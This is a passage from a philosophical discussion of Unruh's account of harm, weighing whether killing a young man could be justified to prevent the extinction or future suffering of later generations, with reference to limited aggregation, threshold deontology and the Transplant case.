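One objection is that the definition also fails to protect the young man, because he will have no well-being once he is dead. Unruh replies that he is already entitled to the benefits of continued life, so preventing them by killing him is like taking something he owns. She also argues that a person about to lose his future is already worse off than he was, and that the wrongness of killing doesn't lie only in its effects on the victim's well-being. The young man can therefore complain about losing his life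 in a way that no merely possible person can complain about not getting one.

The answer may be different if the killing would prevent suffering instead of extinction. Suppose people will certainly be alive in three hundred years, and without the treatment millions of them will spend their lives in agony. They will suffer harm on Unruh's definition whoever they turn out to be, and we don't have to count the value of creating them. If the treatment would almost certainly spare them, limited aggregation also lets us add up their claims, because each claim is strong enough. A threshold deontologist might then agree that the young man may be killed, just as Janik may kill the bystander. But these people's claim is still a claim to be helped. If the five patients in Transplant had no right to the young man's organs, it is hard to see how being born later could give anyone else a right to them.
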